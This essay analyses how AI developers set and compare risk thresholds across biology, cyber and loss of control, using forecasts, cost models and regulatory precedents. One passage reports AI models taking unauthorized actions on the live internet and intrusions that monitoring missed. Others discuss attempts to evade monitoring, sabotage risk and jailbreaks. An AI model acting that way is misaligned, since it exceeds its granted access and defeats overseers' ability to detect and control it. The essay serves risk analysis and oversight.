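Koessler et al. and Campos et al. agree that regulators should set the tolerance, since the public bears the risk. Until then, Campos et al. want developers to consult the public, publish their own tolerances, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. The worked example's tolerance of 50 expected deaths a year would need considerable justification. It is 500 times looser than the British transport limit, the loosest in the table, which corresponds to 0.1 expected deaths a year from accidents that kill 1,000 people.

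An analyst can compare two existing thresholds without knowing how much expected harm society should tolerate. If the cyber threshold allows 4,000 expected deaths a year and the biological one allows 4, the cyber threshold is a thousand times more lenient. The analyst needs to know the right tolerance only to decide which threshold should change.

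## How well the risk in each domain can be estimated

Setting thresholds at equal expected harm requires an estimate of that harm for each domain. Researchers have published numerical estimates for biology and cyber, but the middle half of forecasters' estimates of biological risk spans a factor of 200, and the most careful cyber estimates concern attacks far smaller than a catastrophe. For autonomy, the main published assessment concludes with verbal ratings such as "low". None of these estimates is good enough to show that two thresholds are equal, though they might show that one is a thousand times more lenient than another.

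### Forecasts of an epidemic

The most useful estimates for biology come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Respondents answered again assuming that AI had gained certain abilities, or that certain safeguards were in place.

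| Assumption | Median expert's probability for the year | Expected deaths, at 100,000 per epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 400 |

The figures in the last column are calculated by multiplication, and they are minimums because an epidemic could kill far more than 100,000 people. The safeguards in the last row include measures against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and a law requiring synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders, so the estimate doesn't show how much a developer could achieve alone.

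On these figures, an AI that matched the virologists would add 1,200 expected deaths a year, 24 times the 50 tolerated in the previous section's worked example. Most of the forecasters didn't expect such an AI until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025.

If the experts' conditional forecasts were right, that news should have raised the estimated risk about fivefold. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 people a similar question in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median answer was again 0.3%. These were different people, and they may not have heard about o3 or may have doubted that a troubleshooting test reveals much about laboratory work. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of forecasts about what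 people would believe if some capability existed.

Individual estimates also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the 77 people put the probability at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. Those two probabilities correspond to 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. Disagreement remained wide among the 15 people who best predicted the results of a related experiment, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 0.01% to 0.725%.

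The experiment was a randomized trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks and the materials to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from the summer of 2025, a few of which had their biological safeguards removed. In the internet group, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the group with AI, which would be five people and four people if the groups were about equal in size.

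The median forecaster had expected 12% and 27%, so forecasters greatly overestimated how much the models would help. After hearing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but Parry and colleagues had shown the forecasters each other's answers, so some of that agreement may be conformity. The trial had only about nine successes in total, so it can't rule out that the models doubled a novice's chances.

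The second survey also helps with the harder question of how laboratory skill translates into risk. The forecasters imagined Active Site repeating the trial with newer models. Their median estimate of the epidemic risk was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did.

A simple risk model fits these answers. It assumes that 0.2 percentage points of the risk are unrelated to novices (the survey's definition of "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents) and that the other 0.1 points rise in proportion to novices' success. A fivefold increase in success then gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7%, exactly the forecasters' figure, and a tenfold increase gives 1.2%, close to their 1.3%. The forecasters never stated this split, and three medians are weak evidence for it. But an analyst can use the model to estimate harm from a laboratory result, and needs such an estimate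 to set a threshold.

### A ransomware attack, step by step

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, took a different approach. Instead of asking for one overall probability, the researchers, from SaferAI and several other organizations, built nine risk models of particular kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each has the same form:

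expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

In one scenario, moderately skilled criminals break into a small company through a flaw in internet-facing software. They move through the network, steal a copy of the company's data, encrypt the original, and demand money. The attack succeeds only if every step does, so small gains at several steps compound, as in the previous section's four-step attack.

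To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how each quantity would change if attackers had unrestricted use of a model that could solve certain problems from two public tests of hacking skill. The experts gave best guesses and plausible ranges, then revised them after discussion. The researchers repeatedly drew random values from these ranges to get a distribution for the total damage.

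The figures below are invented, but they show where AI enters the calculation.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Probability of success | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 |
| Expected annual damage | $40 million | $180 million | 4.5 |

The damage more than quadruples, although no single change here is dramatic. Murray and colleagues also found that no single quantity drives the increase across all nine models. The number of attempts was never the largest contributor, partly because more attacks attract more police attention.

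Errors multiply in the same way. The nine experts estimated only the small-company scenario, which required 50 judgements from each. For all nine scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70% lower. Multiplying three quantities that are each 70% too low gives a result that is 97% too low. For the small-company scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts'. The results for the other eight scenarios come from the simulated experts alone, with one human reviewer checking for implausible values.

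These estimates are also becoming outdated. Murray and colleagues ran their last simulations in October 2025. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the models' cyber capabilities as the strongest of any it has released. The researchers estimated that a future AI that solved every task in both tests would pose a much higher risk than the AI of 2025, but the human experts were least certain about this estimate.

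### What recorded losses can check

Analysts can check estimates of cyber risk against far more data than estimates of biological risk, because cyberattacks happen all the time. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. An analyst could therefore reject a model that implied ransomware against small companies already cost $2 trillion a year. Insurance claims and police reports can also be used to check the average damage per successful attack and whether reported attacks are rising.

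They help much less with the rest of the formula. Failed attempts don't lead to claims. Attackers don't publish how many groups exist or how often they try, and victims sometimes keep quiet to protect their reputations. Murray and colleagues found widely differing values for the same statistic in different sources. Even a clear rise in losses wouldn't show that AI had caused it.

AI companies have some information that insurers lack. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to judge how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each attack. The report is good evidence of how criminals use AI but poor evidence of how often they do, because it includes only cases that Anthropic detected and chose to publish.

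The larger problem is that loss records are most informative about less severe attacks, which matter least under the frameworks. A ransomware attack on a small company will never cause $1 billion in damage, let alone the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's severity floor. Murray and colleagues do model sabotage of large infrastructure, but they use simulated experts and count only economic damage, so a death caused by a hospital outage would appear in their totals only through its economic cost.

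### An argument that ends in words

Anthropic's August Risk Report contains a careful argument about misaligned AI systems. It defines risk as expected catastrophic harm and breaks it into three parts: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each part:

risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented

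This has the same form as the cyber models, but Anthropic gives the probabilities in words rather than numbers. It considers severe, widespread, unknown misalignment very unlikely, and thinks it "somewhat likely" that the company would prevent the harm if such misalignment existed. These claims imply a very low total risk, which Anthropic rounds up to "low" because it is less certain than it used to be.

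"Very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" can't be multiplied into a risk estimate, because readers attach different numbers to them. One reader might take them to mean a 1 in 100 chance of occurring and a 1 in 2 chance that the harm gets through, while another might assume 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5. The first reader's estimate of the risk is 250 times the second's, though both readings are consistent with the argument. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a mostly appreciative review, the blogger Zvi notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" lack a strict definition, and says he would lean towards "medium".

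The history of the rating shows how little it conveys. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) still described the risk as very low for a new model, but higher than for earlier ones. The summary of the Claude Mythos 5 system card originally gave the alignment risk as "low", which Anthropic (2026) corrected to "very low" on 25 June to match the body of the document. Someone reading only the summary could not have told which word was the mistake. By August, Anthropic had deliberately raised the rating to "low".

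The ratings don't allow comparisons between domains either. Anthropic's February rating for the risk that individuals or small groups would use its models to obtain known chemical or biological weapons was also "very low but not negligible". If the phrase meant the same probability and severity both times, the matching ratings would be evidence that Anthropic was holding the two domains to one standard. But the company gave no range for it in either case.

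The one number Anthropic gives is an example in which sabotage could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half, making the expected harm from sabotage about half that of the catastrophe itself. Anthropic doesn't give the baseline probability of the catastrophe, which is needed to calculate the absolute increase in risk. Sabotage would add half a percentage point to a baseline of 1%, but only 1 in 2 million to a baseline of 1 in a million.

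Anthropic is even less certain about the risk from automated research. According to passages Zvi quotes, the company's worst case is that effective resources for AI research grow by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year. It considers severe consequences "at least plausible" if AI automates nearly all research, but its staff haven't agreed on a probability.

Anthropic acknowledges some of these weaknesses. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company says it is less confident than before in its assessment of its strongest internal model because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

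### What the 2026 intrusions measure

The company changed its rating in August because its models had broken into other people's computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three such incidents. Claude models were taking hacking tests with their cyber safeguards deliberately switched off, and a configuration error in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. A configuration error can't explain that case.

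These incidents are the nearest thing to frequency data for autonomy. Zvi reports that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in the misconfigured tests, with three real intrusions, or about one in 47,000. Three intrusions is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000. That range spans a factor of 14, much less than the disagreement about epidemics.

This rate comes from models that had been told to hack and had no safeguards, so the rate for ordinary office work might be thousands of times lower. It could also be higher for a future model, or for one with more access. All three intrusions followed from the same configuration error, so we can infer little from them about how often such errors occur.

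The incidents provide more evidence about detection. Anthropic argues that a model trying to do serious harm would probably have to try many times, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. But according to Zvi, Anthropic found the intrusions only in a review of old records, which it began after the trouble at OpenAI. Anthropic could reply that it watches its own staff's use of Claude more closely than outside tests. Even so, the incidents are a good reason to raise its estimate of the share of harm it would fail to prevent, which is one of the three numbers in its formula.

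They don't measure the chance of a catastrophe. None of the 141,006 cases ended in one. A standard statistical rule is that if no events occur in *n* independent trials, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, which here is again about 1 in 47,000. If AI agents carry out 100 million tasks a year, a rate just under that limit would allow around 2,000 catastrophes a year, so the record rules out almost no rate worth worrying about. To show that the yearly probability was below the 1 in 200,000 allowed in the worked example, a developer would need about 60 trillion tasks without a catastrophe, all similar to the tasks it wanted to predict.

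Experts estimated that safeguards would cut the epidemic risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, but they were asked to assume that the safeguards were in place. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters, which block help with biological weapons, were not running on those chats at times between May 2025 and April 2026.

### What a hundredfold error does to a threshold

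The spreads reported above measure different things. The factor of 200 for epidemics is the gap between forecasters' estimates for an event that could happen in many ways. The factor of ten for ransomware is the gap between two groups' estimates of how much AI multiplies one narrow risk. These figures therefore don't show that cyber risk as a whole is 20 times better understood. The verbal ratings for misalignment have no spread only because nobody has recorded one.

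Applying the same error to each domain gives a fair test of how much the threshold changes. Suppose the true risk could be ten times higher or lower than the central estimate, and the tolerance is 50 added expected deaths a year. For biology, the model fitted to the forecasts above implies 100 added deaths for each rise of 5 percentage points in novices' success rate, which starts at 5%. The threshold is therefore a rise of 2.5 points, to 7.5%. The other two rows use the invented figures from the previous section.

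| Threshold | Risk ten times higher | Central estimate | Risk ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices who complete the laboratory tasks (5% without AI) | 5.25% | 7.5% | 30% |
| Break-ins that succeed (1% without AI) | 1.5% | 6% | 51% |
| Attempts to evade monitoring that succeed | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |

Under the pessimistic estimate, almost any measurable help to a novice requires safeguards, while under the optimistic one, a model could raise novices' success rate from 5% to 29% and still be below the threshold. Forecasters disagree by more than the gap between these two estimates. If those at the lower quartile attributed the same third of the risk to novices, no model could exceed the 50-death tolerance by helping novices, because even one that made every novice succeed would add only about 32 expected deaths a year.

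The choice of average also matters, because expected harm depends on the mean, while forecasting studies usually report medians. If nine forecasters say 0.3% and one says 10%, the median is 0.3% but the mean is nearly 1.3%. In the small-company ransomware model, the mean of the human experts' estimates was above the middle half of the distribution. An analyst who used the median for biology and the mean for cyber would make the cyber threshold look more lenient only because of the choice of average.

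### Do the numbers mislead?

Some critics would say that these figures are worse than none. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes the research on AI and biological risk up to then as nascent, often speculative and limited in its methods. Researchers have since run a randomized trial, but forecasters were badly wrong about its result, and wrong in the other direction about how soon AI would match the virologists. These errors are harder to correct for than a consistent bias would be.

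A risk model can also produce an implausible estimate. In Murray and colleagues' results, state espionage did less damage with the AI of 2025 than with no AI. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled spies, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded rare, very expensive attacks and so lowered the mean. Someone who saw only the final figure would think that AI was protecting governments. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

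I think the critics are right about exact numbers, and wrong if they prefer words.

Anthropic's ratings involve the same guesses, but readers can't see them and so can't dispute them. When experts publish numbers, others can find the step where they disagree, and an experiment like Active Site's can then change their minds.

Rough estimates are also enough for some comparisons. The previous section's figures were 4,000 expected deaths a year for a cyber threshold and 4 for a biological one. Suppose each could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. In the worst case the true figures are 400 and 40, and the cyber threshold is still ten times more lenient. If the estimates were 80 and 20, the same errors could easily reverse the order. Developers could therefore state risk in bands, such as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, and outsiders could look for domains that are several bands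 apart.

The severity bands have to mean the same thing in each domain. The research group MIT FutureTech has a severity scale whose top level includes both more than a million deaths and economic losses from $100 billion to over $10 trillion. If a death is valued at $14 million, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $14 trillion, which is 140 times the smallest economic loss at the same level.

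Existing estimates don't reveal a large inequality between biology and cyber. In the forecasts above, AI adds 400 expected deaths a year if novices become five times more successful in the laboratory, and 1,200 if it matches the virologists. If AI raised cyber losses of $300 billion a year by 10%, the extra $30 billion would be equivalent to 300 deaths at OpenAI's implied rate and 3,000 at xAI's old one. The two ranges overlap, but neither describes a model just below a particular developer's threshold. For misalignment, a defensible range would run from nearly zero to well above any plausible tolerance, so it could not show whether the misalignment threshold was stricter or more lenient than the others.

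## Equal marginal cost of reducing risk

The equal-harm standard does not account for the cost of safeguards. Suppose a developer can halve the danger from biological misuse for $7 million a year but has to pay $69 million to halve the danger from loss of control. If it must hold both to the same level of expected harm, it will pay nearly ten times as much for the same improvement in one domain as in the other. Under a rival standard, safeguards are equally strict across domains when the last dollar spent in each prevents the same expected harm. The marginal cost of preventing harm, meaning the cost of preventing one more unit of it, is then equal across domains.

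### The case for moving money

If the last $1 million spent on biological safeguards prevents five expected deaths a year and the last $1 million spent on cyber safeguards prevents one, the developer should move money from cyber to biology. Moving the first million prevents about four more expected deaths a year at no extra cost. As the developer moves more money, each million added to biology prevents fewer deaths, and each million cut from cyber allows more. It should stop when the last million spent on each prevents the same number of deaths, because that allocation minimizes total expected deaths for the budget.

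This argument assumes that the developer can move money freely, that a death counts the same in every domain, and that analysts know roughly what each safeguard achieves.

The Netherlands has tried both approaches on its dikes. After a flood in 1953 killed 1,800 people, a government committee weighed the cost of higher dikes against the damage they would prevent, but only for the richest and most populous area. It set standards for the rest of the coast by comparing potential damage, without considering the cost of the dikes. In 2008 a second committee recommended making every area's standard at least ten times stricter. Kind's *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* found that costs and benefits did not support this increase for every area. They justified stricter standards along the Rhine and Meuse, but many coastal standards already looked relatively high.

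The recommended tenfold increase would have required about €11.5 billion of investment. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues, 2014) reports that the efficient standards saved about €7.8 billion compared with that increase and still greatly improved protection where it was most worthwhile. In 2012, the responsible minister accepted the results as a basis for legislation. An earlier study, *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, suggests why a uniform rule can look better than it is. Along the Rhine, the legal standards were in the middle of the calculated ones, which varied enormously from place to place.

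### A model with three cost scales

A simple model shows what the rule implies. Suppose that spending *x* million dollars a year on safeguards in a domain leaves:

residual harm = *A* × exp(−*x*/*k*)

Here *A* is the expected harm without safeguards, and *k* is the domain's cost scale, in millions of dollars. Each additional *k* million cuts the remaining harm by about 63%, and each halving costs about 0.7*k* million. The harm never reaches zero, and each dollar prevents less harm than the one before. Kind's model uses the same form for dikes, where each additional centimetre of height reduces the probability of a flood by a constant proportion.

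The slope of this curve gives the harm that the next $1 million would prevent:

harm prevented per $1 million = residual harm / *k*

The rule sets this rate equal to a common constant, *r*, in every domain. Therefore:

residual harm = *r* × *k*

At the optimum, the harm that remains in each domain is proportional to that domain's cost scale, so equal marginal cost leaves more residual risk where safeguards are more expensive.

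All the figures in this example are invented. Each domain would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year without safeguards, and the common rate is one expected death per $1 million.

| Domain | Cost scale, *k* | Residual deaths, equal marginal cost | Yearly spending | Residual deaths, equal harm | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | $10 million | 10 | $46 million | 50 | $30 million |
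| Cyber | $40 million | 40 | $129 million | 50 | $120 million |
| Loss of control | $100 million | 100 | $230 million | 50 | $300 million |
| Total | – | 150 | $405 million | 150 | $449 million |

Both allocations leave 150 expected deaths a year, but holding each domain at 50 costs about $44 million more (the spending figures are rounded). This difference doesn't depend on the assumption of 1,000 deaths without safeguards, as long as every domain starts with at least 100.

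Under the equal-harm allocation, the last $1 million prevents about five deaths in biology but only half a death in loss of control. If the developer followed the marginal-cost rule with the same $449 million budget, it would reduce expected deaths from 150 to about 112.

The rate of one death per $1 million keeps the arithmetic simple, but US agencies would pay far more, roughly $14 million, to prevent a death. At $14 million, the residuals would be about 0.7, 2.9 and 7.1. A higher value per life makes the standard stricter in every domain without changing the ratios between the residuals.

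### How the rule moves the trigger

The same calculation determines when safeguards should begin. The first $1 million prevents *A*/*k* deaths, so spending is worthwhile only once *A* is greater than *r* × *k*. In the example, a developer should start adding safeguards when a model without them would cause more than 10 expected deaths a year in biology, 40 in cyber or 100 in loss of control.

The risk models from the earlier example, which had a tolerance of 50 deaths in every domain, turn these figures into capabilities.

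| Domain | Measure | Trigger, equal harm | Trigger, equal marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Trained beginners who complete production | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Cyber | Break-ins that succeed | 6% | 5% |
| Loss of control | Attempts to evade monitoring that succeed | 5% | 10% |

The more expensive the safeguards are, the more dangerous the developer lets a model become before requiring them. An outsider who saw only the expected harm at each threshold would conclude that the developer was ten times more lenient about loss of control than about biology, even though it was willing to spend the same amount per unit of risk reduction in both.

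Fixed costs may make it efficient to set a late trigger and then cut risk by a large amount, which is another reason not to judge a framework by its triggers alone. Suppose running biological filters costs another $20 million a year, however strict they are. It would then make sense to wait until the harm without filters reached about 45 deaths and cut it to 10 in one step. In Kind's model, fixed costs likewise make it cheaper to raise a dike a lot at long intervals than a little every year.

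### Do equal tolerances allocate resources consistently?

Koessler and colleagues argue that a company can allocate its safety resources consistently by setting the same risk tolerance for cyber and CBRN.

This is true if "consistently" means that every domain ends up with the same risk. If it means that money goes where it prevents the most harm, the claim is true only when the cost curves match. If all three domains in the example had a *k* of $50 million, a residual of 50 in each would satisfy both standards. With the cost scales in the table, equal tolerances leave a tenfold gap in what the last $1 million spent achieves.

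Koessler and colleagues add that a company could get the same benefit without tolerances, by estimating risks and allocating resources according to the estimates. But the company also needs to know how much of each risk a given sum would remove. A large risk that no known safeguard reduces may deserve less safeguard spending than a modest risk that a cheap filter nearly eliminates.

They also write in the same paper that a regulator can set a less strict tolerance where safeguards are expensive. If safeguards cost more in one domain than in another, this would make the tolerances unequal. The paper allows both standards, but its claim about consistent allocation applies to only one.

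### What counts as a cost

The largest cost of a safeguard may be the legitimate use it prevents. Suppose each 63% cut in biological risk requires $10 million of filters and staff, but also turns away vaccine researchers whose work would have been worth $30 million. The full cost of each cut is then $40 million, and the efficient residual risk is 40 deaths instead of 10. A cyber filter may also turn away defenders, who then leave flaws for attackers to find, and this added risk reduces the filter's benefit.

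Safeguards also use scarce computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a planner who divides an AI company's computing power between safety, faster progress and serving customers. In this model, a company that does safety work gives up whatever else its computers would have done.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, offers some guidance on which costs to count. Companies can count the cost of installing and running a safety measure, and any direct loss of productivity, such as when a new guard slows a machine, but they must subtract any benefit they get from the measure. These are costs to the company, though. When an AI model refuses to help a medical researcher, the loss falls on the researcher, and the developer may never notice it. The developer's lost sales are a poor measure of that loss, because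 the researcher may simply switch to a rival.

These costs are hard to measure, but moderate errors do limited damage. If a developer believes the cyber cost scale is $80 million when it is really $40 million, it will stop reducing risk at 80 expected deaths instead of 40. It will save about $28 million, but at the example's price of $1 million per death, the 40 extra expected deaths count as a $40 million loss. The net loss is about $12 million, a small fraction of the spending in the table.

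Errors about harm are a more serious difficulty. A developer has to know how much harm remains to tell when to stop, even though the formula for the efficient residual doesn't contain *A*, the original danger. If the original danger is ten times larger than the developer thinks, so is the residual. The marginal-cost standard therefore requires every harm estimate that the equal-harm standard requires, and cost curves as well.

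The curves also change. Loss of control might have a high cost scale only because the methods are immature, and the rule would then permit the most harm in the domain where researchers know least. The remedy is to consider spending on research alongside spending on today's safeguards. In the example, halving the cost scale for loss of control from $100 million to $50 million would reduce yearly spending by about $80 million and expected deaths by 50. Together these are worth about $130 million a year at the example's price.

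### Safeguards that serve several domains

Some safeguards, such as securing a model's weights, reduce risk in more than one domain. Criminals who steal the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring and misuse it for both biological and cyber attacks. The sample risk model in Koessler and colleagues' paper begins with a cyber problem, terrorists stealing weights, and ends with a biological attack.

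Suppose that each year, better security for the weights would cost $10 million and prevent an expected four deaths in biology, five in cyber and three in loss of control. If the developer will spend up to $1 million to prevent one expected death, the security must prevent at least ten to be worth buying. No single domain reaches ten, but the total is 12, so the developer should buy it. For any shared safeguard, the developer should compare the cost with the total harm prevented across all domains.

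HSE gives similar advice about factories. It expects companies to assess risks together and warns them against considering each hazard in isolation.

This makes comparisons between domains less clear. Charging the whole $10 million to biology would make the developer appear to overspend on biology and neglect cyber. Splitting it equally would be just as arbitrary. An analyst can properly compare marginal costs only for safeguards that serve one domain, such as a filter on questions about pathogens, and only after subtracting the harm that shared measures already prevent.

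### Inflated costs

A developer could exploit the standard by exaggerating its costs. If the cyber cost scale is $40 million and the developer claims $160 million, the rule lets it stop at 160 expected deaths instead of 40, which saves it $55 million a year. Koessler and colleagues warn that tolerances already encourage companies to underestimate risk. Under the marginal-cost standard, a company could gain from misreporting either its risk or its costs.

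HSE's rules suggest some defences. Companies may count only the costs that are necessary and sufficient to implement a measure, and HSE expects them to reduce those costs where they can, for example by doing the work during planned maintenance. HSE ignores whether a company can afford the measure. It usually compares what the company does with good practice for that kind of risk, so inspectors rarely have to rely on the company's own calculations.

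An AI regulator could likewise compare each developer's costs with the lowest that any developer has demonstrated. If one company runs an effective biological filter for $10 million, a rival of similar size that claims to need $40 million should have to explain why. This works less well for new safeguards, because there is nothing to compare them with. It also fails if every company underinvests, and HSE warns that a practice isn't necessarily good just because the whole industry follows it.

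### A hard limit with cost-based reduction below it

The most serious objection is that high costs shouldn't excuse high risk. If the cost scale for loss of control were $5 billion, the rule would allow 5,000 expected deaths a year at the example's price. If no safeguard worked, a company following the rule would spend nothing on safeguards. A defender of the rule could reply that holding the model back is also a safeguard, whose cost is the benefit the model would have brought. But a company that compared that benefit with the deaths might still release the model, so the people at risk would have no guaranteed protection.

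HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) likewise criticises cost-benefit rules in general for setting no upper bound on risk. It also rejects two simpler alternatives. Setting the same limits for everyone, for fairness, can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases at excessive cost. Requiring the best available technology everywhere would force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories.

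HSE combines the approaches. It regards risks above an upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. For an individual's yearly risk of death, the limit is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. HSE also considers it intolerable for a major industrial site to have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. Below the upper limit, companies must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Once an individual's risk is below about 1 in a million a year, HSE doesn't usually ask for further reductions, although the legal duty remains.

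The usual test for ALARP comes from a 1949 mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it. The owner may refuse a safety measure only if the sacrifice it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Suppose the regulator in the example adds a limit of 60 expected deaths a year in each domain. Biology, at 10, and cyber, at 40, already meet it. Loss of control has to fall from 100 to 60, which costs another $51 million a year and prevents 40 deaths. That is an average of about $1.3 million per death prevented, whereas the developer would otherwise have stopped at $1 million. The regulator can then judge whether the added protection is worth the extra cost.

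In British practice, ALARP is a compromise between equal marginal cost and equal harm. HSE thinks companies should accept a greater disproportion between cost and benefit when the risk is higher, although it gives no formula. If a developer had to spend up to twice the value of the benefit in biology and up to five times in loss of control, the residuals would fall from 10 and 100 to 5 and 20, and the gap between the domains would shrink from tenfold to fourfold.

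Cost also affects how strictly HSE treats similar risks. It accepts that an old plant may remain more dangerous than a new one, because adding safety equipment later costs more than designing it in. It also uses different criteria when it advises on new housing near a chemical plant, because refusing permission costs less than making existing developments safe. An unreleased AI model resembles the unbuilt houses, though delaying a model may cost far more than refusing permission for housing.

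Even a good combination can be misapplied. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a British government review, argues that companies and regulators pay too much attention to "as low as" and too little to "reasonably practicable". For example, inspectors need not press for improvements below a certain radiation level, but companies came to treat that level as a target. For people off the site, it is 0.02 millisieverts a year, less than a hundredth of what the average person in Britain normally receives. The review also criticizes the industry for cutting individual risks without looking at its risks as a whole, which is the mistake that equal marginal cost is meant to prevent.

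The review proposes replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the risk, according to *A proportionate approach to health and safety risk*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. That could bring British practice closer to equal marginal cost. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government is acting on all the review's recommendations and expects to finish by the end of 2027. HSE was already reviewing its ALARP guidelines in June 2025, but said it didn't intend to change the principles of its wider framework.

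The Dutch also ended up with a combination, calculating three standards for each dike: one from costs and benefits, one from the risk to individuals and one from the risk of many deaths at once. The strictest of the three applied, according to *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands*, a course text. Every dike therefore had to meet the limits on deaths, even if it was expensive, and a cheap one could be made safer than those limits required.

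HSE says the upper limits rarely matter in British industry because most companies keep risks well below them. The yearly risk of death in construction was about 1 in 21,000 in 1999–2000, against a limit of 1 in 1,000. An upper limit for AI might matter much more. Developers have few proven safeguards against loss of control, so they could reach the point where further spending reduces risk very little while the risk is still above the limit. They would then have to hold the model back until someone found a better safeguard.

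## Cost per life saved across government safety rules

Since the 1960s, US agencies have written safety rules for cars, aircraft, workplaces and pollution, each under its own laws. Economists later compared what these rules cost for each life the agencies expected to save. The adopted rules ranged from $100,000 to $132 million per life. Critics have shown that the economists' methods produced much but not all of this spread.

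### Morrall's table

*A Review of the Record* (Morrall, 1986) covered 44 rules that federal agencies had adopted, proposed or rejected. John Morrall was an economist at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal rules.

He started from the agencies' forecasts and lowered those he thought inflated. For instance, where an agency assumed a rule would prevent every accident of some kind, he might assume it would prevent half. He counted two avoided permanent disabilities, or 50 avoided hospital stays, as one life saved. He also discounted costs and benefits by 10% a year, so a life saved in ten years counted as 0.39 of a life saved now.

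Morrall's table, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*, includes 26 final rules. Grouping them by agency gives these costs per life, in 1984 dollars:

| Agency | Final rules | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation agencies (road, rail and air) | 8 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $1.3 million |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | 2 | $100,000 | $700,000 | $1.3 million |
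| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 7 | $300,000 | $19.2 million | $53 million |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | 8 | $500,000 | $31.6 million | $92.5 million |
| Food and Drug Administration | 1 | $132 million | $132 million | $132 million |

Steering columns that collapse in a crash had the lowest cost per life saved, and a rule on DES, a hormone in cattle feed, had the highest.

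OSHA's own rules were as uneven as those of different agencies, so the division of work between agencies cannot be the only cause. OSHA's rules against accidents, including proposed ones, all cost less than $3 million per life saved, while its rules against cancer all cost more than $7 million. Across all agencies, the median cancer rule cost 75 times as much per life saved as the median safety rule. Morrall attributed much of this difference to the underlying laws, which require "reasonable" or "practicable" measures for safety but absolute or near-absolute protection for health.

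OSHA's record suggests that a single rule-maker can be very inconsistent if it follows a different instruction for each hazard. The same could be true of an AI developer, even though it writes the thresholds for all its domains. A framework that requires a halt for one danger and a published report for another gives the developer different instructions.

Morrall's figures are averages, whereas the marginal-cost standard concerns the last dollar spent. OSHA's proposed rule on grain dust would have cost an average of $2.8 million per life saved, but most of the benefit would have come from large export grain elevators and most of the cost from small country ones. Including the small elevators would therefore have cost far more per life saved than the average. Morrall did not have the data to calculate marginal costs for every rule.

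### What the same money could buy

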